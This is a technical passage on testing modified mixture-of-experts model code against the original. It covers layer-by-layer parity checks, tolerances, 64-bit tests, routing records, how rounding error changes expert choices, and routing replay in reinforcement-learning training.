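Both models should also be loaded the same way. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (Bakshi, 2025) compares two copies of one model, one loaded directly in bfloat16 and the other converted with `.to(torch.bfloat16)` after loading. The copies gave different intermediate values and outputs, and Bakshi doesn't know why. A likely cause is that `.to` converts every floating-point tensor, including any that Transformers keeps in 32-bit precision, such as DeepSeek-V4's correction bias.

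Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 122 gigabytes of memory in 32-bit precision, so two copies may not fit at once. The researcher can run the original first, save its values, and then load the modified model. Loading only the first two layers of each model takes less memory, about 7.5 gigabytes per copy. All 48 layers of this model run the same code, so two layers are enough to test nearly all of it. A shortened DeepSeek-V4 would need at least one layer of each type.

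This code does the basic comparison:

```python
def run(model, ids):
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(input_ids=ids, output_hidden_states=True)
    return [*out.hidden_states, out.logits]

reference = run(original, ids)
candidate = run(modified, ids)
for step, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(reference, candidate)):
    print(step, (a - b).abs().max().item())
```

Step 0 is the embedding, the last step is the output logits, and the steps between are the layers. Each line shows the largest absolute difference at that step.

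### From one token to many

TransformerLens recommends testing a single token first, then five to ten, then longer texts. Most bugs already appear with one token, which leaves less to search through.

However, a one-token test can't find mistakes in how attention compares tokens. When there is only one token, an ordinary attention layer gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query and key contain, so a wrong rotary convention would pass the one-token test but fail with several tokens.

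If any step differs by more than rounding would explain, the first such step is the place to look, since the error then spreads to everything after it. TransformerLens lists common causes in order of frequency. The most useful entries for a rewritten model are these:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values are close, but the logits are off everywhere | Wrong base or scaling in the rotary position embedding |
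| Queries, keys and values match, but the attention output drifts | Wrong number of key-value heads, or a wrong split into heads |
| Embeddings and first layer are off | Missing embedding scale |
| Residual stream is off by a constant factor | Missing offset in the normalisation weights |
| Output logits are flat or saturated at the extremes | Missing soft cap on the logits |
| Attention puts nearly all its weight on one token | Missing soft cap on the attention scores |
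| Normalised vectors are off by a tiny amount | Wrong epsilon in the normalisation |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 32 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so each set serves eight query heads. This grouping is easy to get wrong because code that assigns the sets in the wrong order still produces tensors of the right shape, even though most query heads use the wrong set.

Only some model families use an embedding scale, a norm offset or soft caps, so code adapted from another family may leave them out. Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, multiplies each embedding by the square root of its dimension. It also stores each normalisation weight as its difference from 1, so the code must add 1 before multiplying. A soft cap replaces a score $s$ with $c \tanh(s/c)$, which keeps it between $-c$ and $c$. With a cap of 30, a score of 60 becomes 28.9, while a score of 1 hardly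 changes.

Epsilon, the stabilising constant inside RMSNorm's square root, has a larger effect when the vector is small. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running and fine-tuning open-weight models, reports that one normalisation step in Meta's Llama 4 needs an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, but that some code used $10^{-6}$. This mistake changes the result by about 0.0005% if the vector's mean square is 1, and by about 4% if the mean square is 0.0001.

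A wrapper can also replace a correct epsilon without the user's knowledge. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading a version of GPT-2 that works without normalisation. The code has to reset epsilon explicitly because TransformerLens overwrites the model's value.

### Comparing the steps inside an MoE layer

If the first difference appears in an MoE layer, the comparison can continue through that layer's steps in order: router input, router logits, selection scores, chosen experts, gate weights and routed output. If the router logits match but the chosen experts don't, the fault is probably in the scoring function, the correction bias or the group rule. If the experts match but the gate weights don't, the normalisation or the scaling factor is probably wrong. If only the routed output differs, that leaves the experts themselves as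 the possible source.

Each variable needs its own comparison. For example, llama.cpp's fused operation for choosing experts has two outputs, but its tests checked only the last one until release b7600. That release also made the tests accept results in any order. A parity test should similarly ignore order, because two programs may list the same experts in different orders. Sorting each token's experts by number, while keeping each gate weight with its expert, prevents the test from failing because of order alone.

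### Tolerances

According to TransformerLens, the largest difference between its wrapper and Hugging Face's original is typically below $5 \times 10^{-5}$ in 32-bit precision with `eager` attention, and a difference of $10^{-4}$ or more is suspicious. With SDPA, PyTorch's faster attention, rounding alone can account for differences of up to about $5 \times 10^{-4}$. In bfloat16, TransformerLens treats differences below $10^{-2}$ as rounding.

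These figures come from experience with one library and a single forward pass. They are absolute differences, so the bfloat16 figure is hard to apply to large values. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. A single rounding step in an output logit of 20 is therefore about twelve times the tolerance. For large values, dividing the difference by the size of the values is more informative, and using 32-bit precision avoids most of the problem.

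The maximum logit error for each token is a better measure than the mean error over a whole text, because routing errors often affect only some tokens, and a mean can hide a serious error in a few of them. Suppose one token in a text of 1,000 has logits that are all wrong by 0.05, and the others match exactly. The mean error is only $5 \times 10^{-5}$, while the maximum is 0.05. *Logit comparison*, a guide for users of Modular's inference engine MAX, describes the mean absolute error. It advises users to set their own thresholds, and to compare individual layers if the logits fail the comparison.

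### The 64-bit test

A small difference between the two programs' outputs could come from a bug or from accumulated rounding. To tell which, TransformerLens recommends repeating the comparison with both programs in 64-bit precision. If the difference falls by about eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding. If it stays about the same size, the programs compute different functions.

The test works because rounding error depends on the precision, while the error from a bug, such as a wrong constant, mostly doesn't. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits and a 64-bit one keeps 53. The 29 extra digits make each rounding error about 540 million times smaller.

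The epsilon mistake shows why the 64-bit comparison is worth running. With a mean square of 1, using $10^{-6}$ in place of $10^{-5}$ changes a normalised value of 1 by about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$. That is well within the 32-bit tolerance, so the mistake would pass an ordinary parity test at that step. In 64-bit precision the difference would still be $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, while rounding alone should produce a difference closer to $10^{-15}$.

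The test can also show that a difference that looks too large is not a bug. In *Differences between implementations*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user found errors of about 0.01 in 32-bit precision and thought them highly suspicious. Another user pointed out that these were sums of many small errors and recommended the same change of precision as a quick check.

Some results fall between the two cases. Model code often converts particular values to 32 bits, whatever precision the rest of the model uses. The patched router for Qwen3 does this with `logits.float()`, which raises the precision of bfloat16 logits but lowers that of 64-bit ones. The difference may then stop shrinking at around $10^{-7}$. Replacing such conversions with `.double()` in both models shows whether they are the cause. Rounding can also occasionally change which experts are chosen, even in correct code, and cause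 a much larger difference, so it helps to check that both runs chose the same experts.

Few researchers can run a whole large model in 64-bit precision, but the two-layer version of Qwen3-30B-A3B needs only about 15 gigabytes.

### Weight processing

Some interpretability tools change the weights on purpose. `TransformerBridge` does so in compatibility mode. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes four changes that it makes by default:

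| Change | Why the predictions should stay the same | Values that change |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the normalisation's weights into the next matrix | The two multiplications become one | Output of the normalisation |
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway | Residual stream |
| Centre the output matrix | Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit | Output logits |
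| Fold the value biases into the output bias | Attention weights sum to one | Value vectors |

Folding works for LayerNorm much as it does for RMSNorm, except that LayerNorm also adds a learned vector $\beta$. If $n$ is the centred and rescaled vector, $W$ and $b$ are the next step's matrix and bias, and $W'$ is the folded matrix defined earlier, then

$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = W'n + b', \qquad b' = b + W\beta.$$

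TransformerLens' *Further comments* gives this formula and calls the two versions computationally equivalent. But a hook on the normalisation now returns $n$. Multiplying $n$ by the original $W$ would give the wrong result, so recorded inputs and stored matrices have to come from the same version of the model.

Centring the residual stream is safe only if the model uses LayerNorm. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* describes centring as deleting one direction of the stream, which later layers can't read because LayerNorm removes it. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so later layers can read that direction. For example, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 1) into (1, −1), with or without centring it first. RMSNorm gives about (1.34, 0.45) without centring and (1, −1) with it. Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, so centring its writing weights would change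 the model.

Centring the output matrix shifts all the logits for a token by the same amount. For example, the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, but their probabilities don't change. A parity test on raw logits would show an error of 0.5, so the test should compare log-probabilities instead. TransformerLens displays a warning that processed logits won't match Hugging Face's because of folding, but folding alone should change only the rounding.

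Adding the same constant to all of a model's logits doesn't change their softmax, unless the model applies a soft cap after the constant is added. The cap is nonlinear, so the shift would change the differences between the capped logits. In a router, the effect of a shift also depends on the function applied to the logits. Subtracting a constant from all of Qwen3's router logits changes nothing, because Qwen3 applies a softmax to them. DeepSeek-V3's router applies a sigmoid to each logit separately, so the same subtraction would change the gate weights and could change the chosen experts.

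The TransformerLens guidance for finding an error in weight processing is to run the test first with `no_processing=True`, which adds the older hook names but leaves the weights alone. If that version matches the original and the processed one doesn't, the forward pass is fine. The developer then turns on one processing step at a time, and the first one that causes a mismatch contains the error. Each attempt needs a freshly loaded model, and the reference should be a separate copy, because processing overwrites the weights and the library can't undo it.

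### Recomputing the routed output

A program can pass every test so far and still save the wrong variable. To check a routing record, the researcher can use it to recompute the layer's output. For one token, let $\hat{I}$ and $\hat{g}_i$ be the recorded experts and gate weights, and compute

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i \in \hat{I}} \hat{g}_i\,E_i(x).$$

A hook on the router captures the input $x$. The researcher can run each expert $E_i$ directly from the stored weights, so the check doesn't rely on the modified code. The result should match the layer's routed output $y$ up to rounding.

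Suppose the router logits are 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0, as in the earlier comparison of routing rules, and the model keeps two experts and renormalises their weights to 0.525 and 0.475. A program that saves the weights before renormalisation records 0.4592 and 0.4155, which sum to about 0.875. The vector recomputed from these saved weights has the right direction but only about 0.875 of the right length. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, measures only direction and would give a score of 1, so the check has to compare lengths as well.

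The kind of mismatch often identifies the mistake:

| Fault in the record | Effect on the recomputed vector |
|---|---|
| Gate weights before renormalisation | Right direction, with a length ratio that varies from token to token |
| Scaling factor $\lambda$ left out | Right direction, with a length ratio of $1/\lambda$ for every token |
| Normalised selection scores in place of gate weights | Usually the wrong direction |
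| Wrong expert numbers, or rows from another token | Wrong direction, often by a wide margin |

A vector recomputed with the wrong weights can still have a high cosine similarity to the true one. In the earlier example, where a correction bias of +0.3 favoured expert 3, the true gate weights were 0.586 and 0.414, and the normalised selection scores were 0.488 and 0.512. If the two experts' outputs are perpendicular and equally long, using the selection scores as weights gives a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the error is 19% of the true vector's length.

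If the model has shared experts, $\hat{y}$ should be compared with the output of the routed experts alone, which a hook on the experts' module usually captures. The MoE block's output also includes the shared experts' output, so it would not match $\hat{y}$ even if the recorded routing variables were all correct.

The test can give different results on a CPU and a GPU. In PyTorch, `.detach().cpu()` copies a tensor from the GPU, but if the tensor is already on the CPU, the result shares its memory. Suppose a patch saves the gate weights this way and the next line renormalises them in place with `weights /= weights.sum(-1, keepdim=True)`. On a GPU, the saved values stay at 0.459 and 0.415. On a CPU, they change with the originals to 0.525 and 0.475. A 64-bit test on a CPU would then pass, but the full experiment on a GPU would record the wrong weights. If the line that saves the weights also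 calls `.clone()`, both machines record the values from before renormalisation, and the CPU test fails, revealing the mistake.

### Changing a recorded variable

Recomputing the output checks the chosen experts and the gate weights, but not the selection scores, which aren't part of the sum. Comparing the top $k$ recorded scores with the chosen experts catches some errors in the scores, but not a wrong scale. For example, it would miss logits saved in place of probabilities, which would make the selection margins wrong.

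Changing the variable inside the forward pass is a stronger test. In the DeepSeek-V3 example without groups, expert 2's selection score was about 0.053 below that of expert 3, the last expert chosen. Adding 0.05 to expert 2's score should change nothing, while adding 0.06 should replace expert 3 with expert 2. If the switch doesn't happen between those two values, the layer isn't ranking the recorded scores.

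Doubling expert 1's gate weight after normalisation should change the layer's output by exactly $g_1E_1(x)$, up to rounding. If nothing changes, the program has edited a copy that the model doesn't use. This comparison should use the edited layer's output, because the effects on later layers are hard to predict. A second test is to write the recorded gate weight back unchanged, which should leave the output the same. If the output changes, writing the value back has altered something else, such as the number format.

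### Bugs in released models

llama.cpp had a routing bug when running GLM-4.7-Flash, Z.ai's open-weight MoE model. According to Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, llama.cpp scored the experts with a softmax instead of the sigmoid the model needs, which caused looping and poor outputs. llama.cpp's developers had fixed the bug by 21 January 2026, and Unsloth asked users to download its converted files again.

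A missing setting seems to have caused it. The model card *GLM 4.7 Flash APEX GGUF* explains that llama.cpp converts this model with code for the older DeepSeek-V2 family. That code uses softmax if the file doesn't name a scoring function. Unsloth has since added `"scoring_func": "sigmoid"` to the configuration in its copy of the model.

The card lists 64 routed experts with four chosen per token, and a routing method called `noaux_tc`, DeepSeek's name for routing with a correction bias. With 64 experts, softmax scores average 0.016, whereas sigmoid scores are often near 0.5. A bias of 0.05 is therefore a small correction to a sigmoid score but three times the average softmax score. If llama.cpp added the same biases to the softmax scores, the biases alone could have determined many of the expert choices.

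Looping text has many possible causes, including bad sampling settings, but a layer-by-layer comparison should have found this one quickly. The model's first layer is dense, so it would have matched. In the second layer, the router logits would have matched, but the scores computed from them would not.

Benchmarks catch some bugs of this kind. Unsloth also reports that Meta and vLLM's developers fixed a bug in the code for Llama 4, another MoE model, that wrongly shared one normalisation of the queries and keys across all attention heads. The fix raised the score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 68.58% to 71.53%. vLLM's developers later measured Llama 4 Maverick at between 80.2% and 80.4% on the same benchmark, depending on the hardware and number format, against Meta's reported 80.5%. Such a comparison would reveal a bug that lowered the score by three points, but not one that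 lowered it by 0.2.

A low benchmark score can come from a bug in the benchmark code rather than in the model's code. Unsloth found that Llama 3.1 8B should score about 68.2% on MMLU but can score as low as 35% when the test is implemented incorrectly.

### What a passing test leaves out

Short tests in 32-bit precision can miss errors that appear only with long texts or 16-bit arithmetic. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) describes one that requires both. In its mixed bfloat16 mode, the Keras version of Gemma stored token positions in bfloat16, which rounded positions 8190 and 8191 to 8192, so the rotary embedding gave both tokens the same rotation. A parity test in 32-bit precision would miss this error at any length, because both positions are exact. A ten-token test in bfloat16 would also miss it, because the format represents whole numbers exactly up to 256. Hugging Face's code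 had a similar fault until version 4.38.2. According to a post reproduced in the Hugging Face discussion *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, all the Gemma fixes together reduced the error by a factor of 100, mainly on long sequences.

Some parts of a model affect the output only when the text is long enough. For example, some models limit attention to a window of recent tokens, and code that ignores the limit still gives correct results for any text that fits inside the window. DeepSeek-V4's indexer also has no effect on short texts. At least one test should therefore use a text long enough for all of these parts to affect the output, and at least one should run in the same precision as the experiment.

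Feeding both models the same token IDs doesn't test how each program prepares its input. The newsletter Weekly Project News describes a report that Gemma 4 repeated itself endlessly in llama.cpp, and traces the problem to a missing beginning-of-text token in the converted model. Requests through the chat interface avoided the problem. A parity test on identical IDs would have passed despite the fault. Chat templates, which add the markers around each turn of a conversation, can cause similar trouble, so the researcher should separately compare the IDs that each program produces from the same conversation.

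Generation needs a separate test because it uses the cache. The researcher can generate some text with the modified model, run one pass over the finished text, and compare the logits from the two runs at each position. When comparing an inference engine with research code, the researcher may also compare different quantities by mistake. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user reports large gaps between the two programs, and the first question in reply is whether the user's numbers are logits or log-probabilities.

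Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, can change the model's output separately from any change to the code. To test only the code, the researcher can convert the quantised weights back to 32-bit numbers and load them into both the original and the modified code. For gpt-oss, whose experts OpenAI released only in a 4-bit format, these converted weights are the only reference available. This test doesn't measure the effect of quantisation. Unsloth measures that effect with KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another, and with "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. A 4-bit version of Gemma 3 27B scores about 71% on MMLU, close to the 16-bit model's 71.5%, but its KL divergence from that model is about 0.024, whereas identical models would give zero. A routing study of a 4-bit version may therefore not describe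 the original model, even if their scores are almost the same.

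## Rounding error and changes of expert

When two correct programs run the same weights on the same text, differences in only the last digits of their arithmetic can make an MoE layer send a token to different experts. In 16-bit precision, which is normal for these models, this can happen to most tokens in at least one layer.

### How a rounding error changes the expert

Computers round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPU programs usually keep running totals in 32-bit precision, which makes the effect much smaller, and then round the result to 16 bits. Each router logit in Qwen3-30B-A3B is a sum of 2,048 products, which a program can add in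 many orders.

The order of addition depends on the kernel, the GPU routine that does the sum. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* that frameworks such as PyTorch may pick different kernels for different hardware, batch sizes or number formats. In an inference engine, the batch size changes constantly as requests join and leave. A prompt may share one pass with three other requests and the next with 300. The same engine can therefore produce slightly different numbers for the same prompt from one run to the next.

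Suppose two experts compete for the last place in a layer, and exact arithmetic would give them logits of 1.503 and 1.500. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart, so both logits round to 1.5. The choice then depends on how the top-k routine breaks ties, which may differ between programs.

Accumulated errors can also reverse the order of two experts. Suppose their exact logits are 1.503 and 1.505, so the second expert should rank higher. Small errors earlier in the pass could turn these logits into 1.5041 and 1.5036. The halfway point between 1.5 and the next bfloat16 number is about 1.5039, so they round to 1.5078 and 1.5, and the first expert ranks higher by a full bfloat16 step.

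When expert $b$ replaces expert $a$ at a near tie, both have almost the same gate weight $g$. The layer's output therefore changes by about

$$g\,\bigl(E_b(x) - E_a(x)\bigr).$$

This change does not shrink as the two scores get closer. Take a layer with eight chosen experts whose outputs are perpendicular, equally long and equally weighted. Replacing one of them with another expert of the same kind changes the sum by half its length, whereas rounding a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. The effect can be larger in models with fewer active experts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that runs only one of 16 experts per token, so a change of expert replaces the layer's whole output.

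The new output enters the residual stream and alters the input of every later router. Attention then carries the difference to later tokens.

In the TransformerLens project's tests on Mixtral in half precision, the absolute error in the output logits, compared with the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The project describes this as more variable than usual and attributes it to changes of expert. Like a mean error, the standard deviation gives little information about the worst-affected tokens.

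### How often two engines disagree

Ma and colleagues measured the problem by running Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang on 2,048 mathematics problems, which produced about 20 million tokens of answers. They then passed the problems and answers through the training library Megatron and compared the experts selected in each program.

About 10% of the choices differed, where a choice is the set of eight experts selected for one token at one layer. Because each token goes through 48 routers, 94% of tokens had different experts in at least one layer, and the average was about six layers per token. A choice counts as different even if only one of the eight experts changed. If most changes were of that kind, only a little over 1% of individual expert selections would differ.

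Ma and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to each generated token. With $r$ for Megatron's probability divided by SGLang's, they estimated the KL divergence as the average of

$$r - 1 - \ln r.$$

The result was $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ for Qwen3-30B-A3B and $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for Qwen3-8B, a dense model from the same family. Megatron's probability would have to be about 5.6% higher than SGLang's for every token in the MoE model, and 3.6% higher in the dense one, to give the same values. The gap between the models is much wider for large errors, as tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

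Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using other software and a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which has 24 layers and chooses four experts per token. They compared Transformers with vLLM, both in bfloat16, at 6,000 positions from 250 texts. The two programs chose different experts in 3.69 layers on average, and only 8.0% of positions had the same experts in all 24.

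vLLM's faster features were not to blame. Yu and colleagues turned off prefix caching and ran the model without compiled graphs. They also gave vLLM each text as a prompt and had it generate a single token, so the disagreement did not come from generating a long answer one token at a time.

The disagreements are not spread evenly over tokens. If each layer disagreed independently with probability 3.69/24, or about 0.154, the share of positions that agree at every layer would be

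$$(1 - 0.154)^{24} \approx 0.018.$$

Letting the probability vary between layers would only lower this figure. The observed 8.0% is more than four times as high, so the disagreements must cluster in some positions. The pattern is stronger in the Qwen3 results. If changes occurred independently at a rate of 10% per layer, 0.6% of tokens would have identical routes through all 48 layers, but about 6% did.

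The changes may cluster because a change in one layer makes changes in later layers more likely, or because some tokens have close scores in many layers at once. These counts are not enough to separate the two explanations.

### How the output error grows

Yu and colleagues also checked whether output errors were larger at positions where the experts differed in more layers. At each position they compared the two programs' log-probabilities for up to 256 of the most likely next tokens. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.240 where the experts matched in every layer and 0.457 where they differed in seven or more.

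A log-probability error of 0.5 changes a probability by a factor of about 1.65. Larger errors occurred in 4.5% of comparisons where all layers agreed, and in 18.5% where at least seven disagreed. In a dense control model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, they occurred in 0.003% of comparisons.

Some of these disagreements could be harmless ties. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the count with only those disagreements in which the gap between the fourth and fifth experts was larger than 0.001. The trend remained:

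| Layers that disagree | 0 | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1, counting every disagreement | 0.47% | 0.68% | 1.11% | 1.65% | 3.73% |
| Errors above 0.5, counting only gaps over 0.001 | 6.40% | 9.42% | 14.72% | 20.52% | 30.78% |
| Standard deviation, counting only gaps over 0.001 | 0.284 | 0.320 | 0.405 | 0.460 | 0.597 |

This is a correlation, as Yu and colleagues point out, and larger errors may cause more changes of expert as well as result from them. Routing at the current position doesn't explain the whole gap between the models, because even positions with full agreement had about three times the dense model's standard deviation. One possible reason is that the experts differed at earlier tokens, whose keys and values the current token reads. Yu and colleagues could not test this on tokens without earlier differences, because the two programs agreed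 on every earlier route for only 0.25% of tokens.

### Routing replay

Routing replay can test for cause, because it makes one program use the experts that another program chose. Ma and colleagues recorded SGLang's choices and forced them on Megatron. Let $\hat{I}$ be the set of experts that SGLang chose for a token at some layer, and let $x$ and $s = Wx$ be the router's input and logits in Megatron. The layer then computes

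$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \hat{I}} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \hat{I}} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

Only $\hat{I}$ comes from the recording. Suppose a layer chooses two experts, and Megatron computes logits of 2.000, 1.503 and 1.500 for the top three. Without replay, Megatron would run experts 1 and 2 with gate weights of 0.622 and 0.378. If SGLang chose experts 1 and 3, replay makes Megatron run those two instead. The gate weights are the same to three decimal places, but expert 3 is a different network from expert 2.

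Replay reduced the KL divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B from $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ to $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$, close to the dense model's $6.4 \times 10^{-4}$. If the dense model is a fair baseline, changes of expert caused nearly 90% of the MoE model's extra divergence. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation in Yu and colleagues' data, although it comes from a different model.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models, including a new measurement of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral first.

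| Model | KL divergence, without → with replay | Tokens per million off by more than a factor of two, without → with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.00137 → 0.00070 | 254 → 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.00406 → 0.00117 | 2,250 → 216 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.00103 → 0.00050 | 98 → 1.1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.00037 → 0.00019 | 17 → 0.7 |

Replay helped in models with from eight experts per layer (Mixtral) to 128 (Qwen3), and with both softmax routers and Moonlight's sigmoid router. Large errors became at least ten times rarer in every model, but the KL divergence fell by only about half in three of the four. This is roughly what one would expect if changes of expert cause most of the sudden jumps and ordinary rounding causes the rest.

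Replay does not remove ordinary rounding error, because Megatron still computes its own attention, router inputs, gate weights and expert outputs, all of which can differ slightly from SGLang's.

To reduce that part as well, Washbourne and colleagues combined replay with higher precision when they trained ZAYA1-8B. In both vLLM and their training program, they ran most of the model in bfloat16 but switched the same few operations to 32-bit, including the router's softmax, the additions to the residual stream and the final output matrix. Each measure brought the programs closer together, and with both the KL divergence was $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$.

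### Replaying a whole text

Replay has to cover every earlier token, including the prompt. Ma and colleagues explain that routing at earlier positions determines the keys and values that later tokens attend to. The gaps that vLLM 0.21 leaves for cached prompt tokens are therefore a problem even when only the answer is being studied. If the program chooses its own experts for those tokens, the answer will depend on slightly different keys and values.

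An answer can have two valid routing records for the same tokens if the engine preempts the request and later recomputes its keys and values, because it may choose different experts the second time. The tokens generated before the pause depend on the first set of choices and those generated after it depend on the second, so no single replayed pass can match both. Ma and colleagues describe this problem for answers interrupted by an update to the model's weights. One of their solutions, which also suits a paused request, is to run one pass over the text before the pause with the old choices, and another over the whole text with the new choices for that earlier part.

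A replayed pass also shows where the two programs disagree. In the example above, expert 3 runs even though expert 2 has the higher logit, so the selection margin is −0.003. In a model without expert groups, a negative margin means the second program would have chosen differently, and the size of the margin shows by how much.

### Replay in training

In reinforcement learning, a change of expert can cause training to update the wrong expert. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, gives an example. If the engine generates a token with experts 2 and 7 but the training program routes the same token to 2 and 8, the update changes expert 8, which did not help produce the token, and misses expert 7, which did.

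Ma and colleagues found that such errors can ruin a training run. In their main tests with one update per batch, three runs without replay collapsed between steps 60 and 105, while none of the runs with replay collapsed within 180 steps. A run with the router's weights frozen still collapsed, at about step 120, so drift in the router alone can't have been responsible.

Other developers are less sure that replay is always needed. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that replay changes what is being trained, because the update improves a model with forced experts rather than the model that chooses its own. In their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, when they made one update per batch, the most stable method was a simple algorithm that reweights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Replay became essential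 only when they split each batch into several updates.

This is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' results, since one of their three collapsed runs used a capped version of the same correction. The two teams' training recipes differ in many ways, which could explain the different results. RadixArk says that replay may have only a limited effect when generation and training run at the same time, because there are other sources of mismatch. It left replay off in its own large demonstration run. The evidence that replay brings two programs' outputs closer together is much stronger than the evidence that every training run needs it.

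Estimates of the slowdown vary just as widely. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45% with a version built on the training framework veRL. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.9% for its own system but 32% for veRL in the same configuration.

### Consequences for interpretability

A routing record describes one run. If a researcher generates an answer in one program and reads its routing from a later pass in another, and the two programs disagree as often as SGLang and Megatron did, about 90% of the choices at individual layers will be right, but 94% of tokens will have at least one wrong choice in their route. Nuriyev and Kulp are right that routing is deterministic up to floating-point error, but that error affects the routes of nearly all tokens.

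Rounding error matters more for some claims than for others. A count of how often each expert runs over a million tokens should change little if swaps between two experts with close router scores go both ways about equally often. A claim that a certain token went to expert 17 in layer 20 needs more care, and so does any analysis that uses the whole sequence of experts to identify the token.

Replay also helps with parity tests in bfloat16. Making the modified model use the experts that the original model chose removes the jumps that a change of expert causes, so any large remaining difference must have another cause. Testing this way takes much less memory than the 64-bit test.

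### Using selection margins

The selection margin shows which choices could have changed. If no selection score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between two runs, every choice with a margin above $2\varepsilon$ must be the same in both, because the lowest chosen score can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ and the highest rejected score can rise by at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee applies to routers that rank all their experts together. A router that first discards groups of experts needs the same check on the gap between groups.

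A researcher has to measure $\varepsilon$, which can be done by running some of the texts twice under different conditions and comparing the scores at each layer. $\varepsilon$ should be larger in later layers, where the inputs have had more chances to diverge. The largest score difference in a sample may not be the largest overall, so a cautious threshold would be higher than $2\varepsilon$.

A small fixed threshold is not safe. Yu and colleagues found many disagreements with gaps larger than 0.001, enough to sort positions by the number of such disagreements at each. It also matters whether the gap is measured in probabilities or logits. In a softmax router, if the last chosen expert has a probability of about 0.03, a probability gap of 0.001 corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.033, which is about two bfloat16 steps for logits between 2 and 4. Logit margins are easier to compare with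 rounding error when the router ranks by softmax.

Once the threshold is set, the researcher can report results for secure choices separately from the rest. Dropping the insecure choices could bias a study, because tokens with close scores may differ in meaning or position from tokens with clearly separated scores.

### Repeating the run

Repeating a run gives a baseline for how much routing changes by chance. Running the same batch twice in the same way may produce identical numbers and reveal nothing, so the second run should differ in something that ought not to matter, such as the batch size or the engine. With the expert numbers from two runs in arrays of shape layers × tokens × $k$, the comparison is short:

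```python
a = run_1.sort(dim=-1).values
b = run_2.sort(dim=-1).values
changed = (a != b).any(dim=-1)        # layers × tokens

changed.float().mean()                # share of choices that differ
changed.any(dim=0).float().mean()     # share of tokens affected
```

Suppose replacing a word with a synonym changes 12% of the expert choices for a text, but 10% also differ between two runs of the unchanged text. Most of the 12% is then noise. Researchers have to measure this baseline on the same model and software as the experiment, because the rates in the two studies came from particular pairs of programs. Batch size can also bias a comparison. If prompts of one kind all run in large batches and prompts of another kind all run one at a time, a difference in routing may come from the kernels. Mixing the prompts at random avoids this.

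### Higher precision and fixed kernels

Higher precision makes near ties less common. In fp16, the other common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so 1.503 and 1.500 no longer round to the same value. But fp16 covers a much smaller range than bfloat16. Washbourne and colleagues considered using fp16 throughout but preferred bfloat16 with selected operations in 32-bit.

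Computing only the router's logits in 32-bit removes most exact ties but doesn't correct the router's input, which already contains rounding errors from earlier layers. Running the whole model in 32-bit makes each rounding error about 65,000 times smaller, because the format keeps 16 more binary digits than bfloat16. If changes of expert became rarer in the same proportion, the average for Qwen3-30B-A3B would fall from six layers per token to about one change in every 11,000 tokens. This rough estimate assumes that the GPU doesn't use a shorter format for 32-bit multiplication, as some can.

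A 32-bit run is easier to reproduce, but it may not match what the model does in normal use. If users run the model in bfloat16, some tokens go to experts that the 32-bit version would not choose. Replay is better for studying an answer that a bfloat16 engine has already produced, while 32-bit precision is simpler for a general analysis of what the weights compute.

Batch-invariant kernels add up each token's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, so other requests don't affect a prompt's result. Ma and colleagues credit Thinking Machines Lab with developing such kernels in 2025. Zheng and colleagues note that engines often run without them because they reduce throughput, but slower runs are usually acceptable in research.

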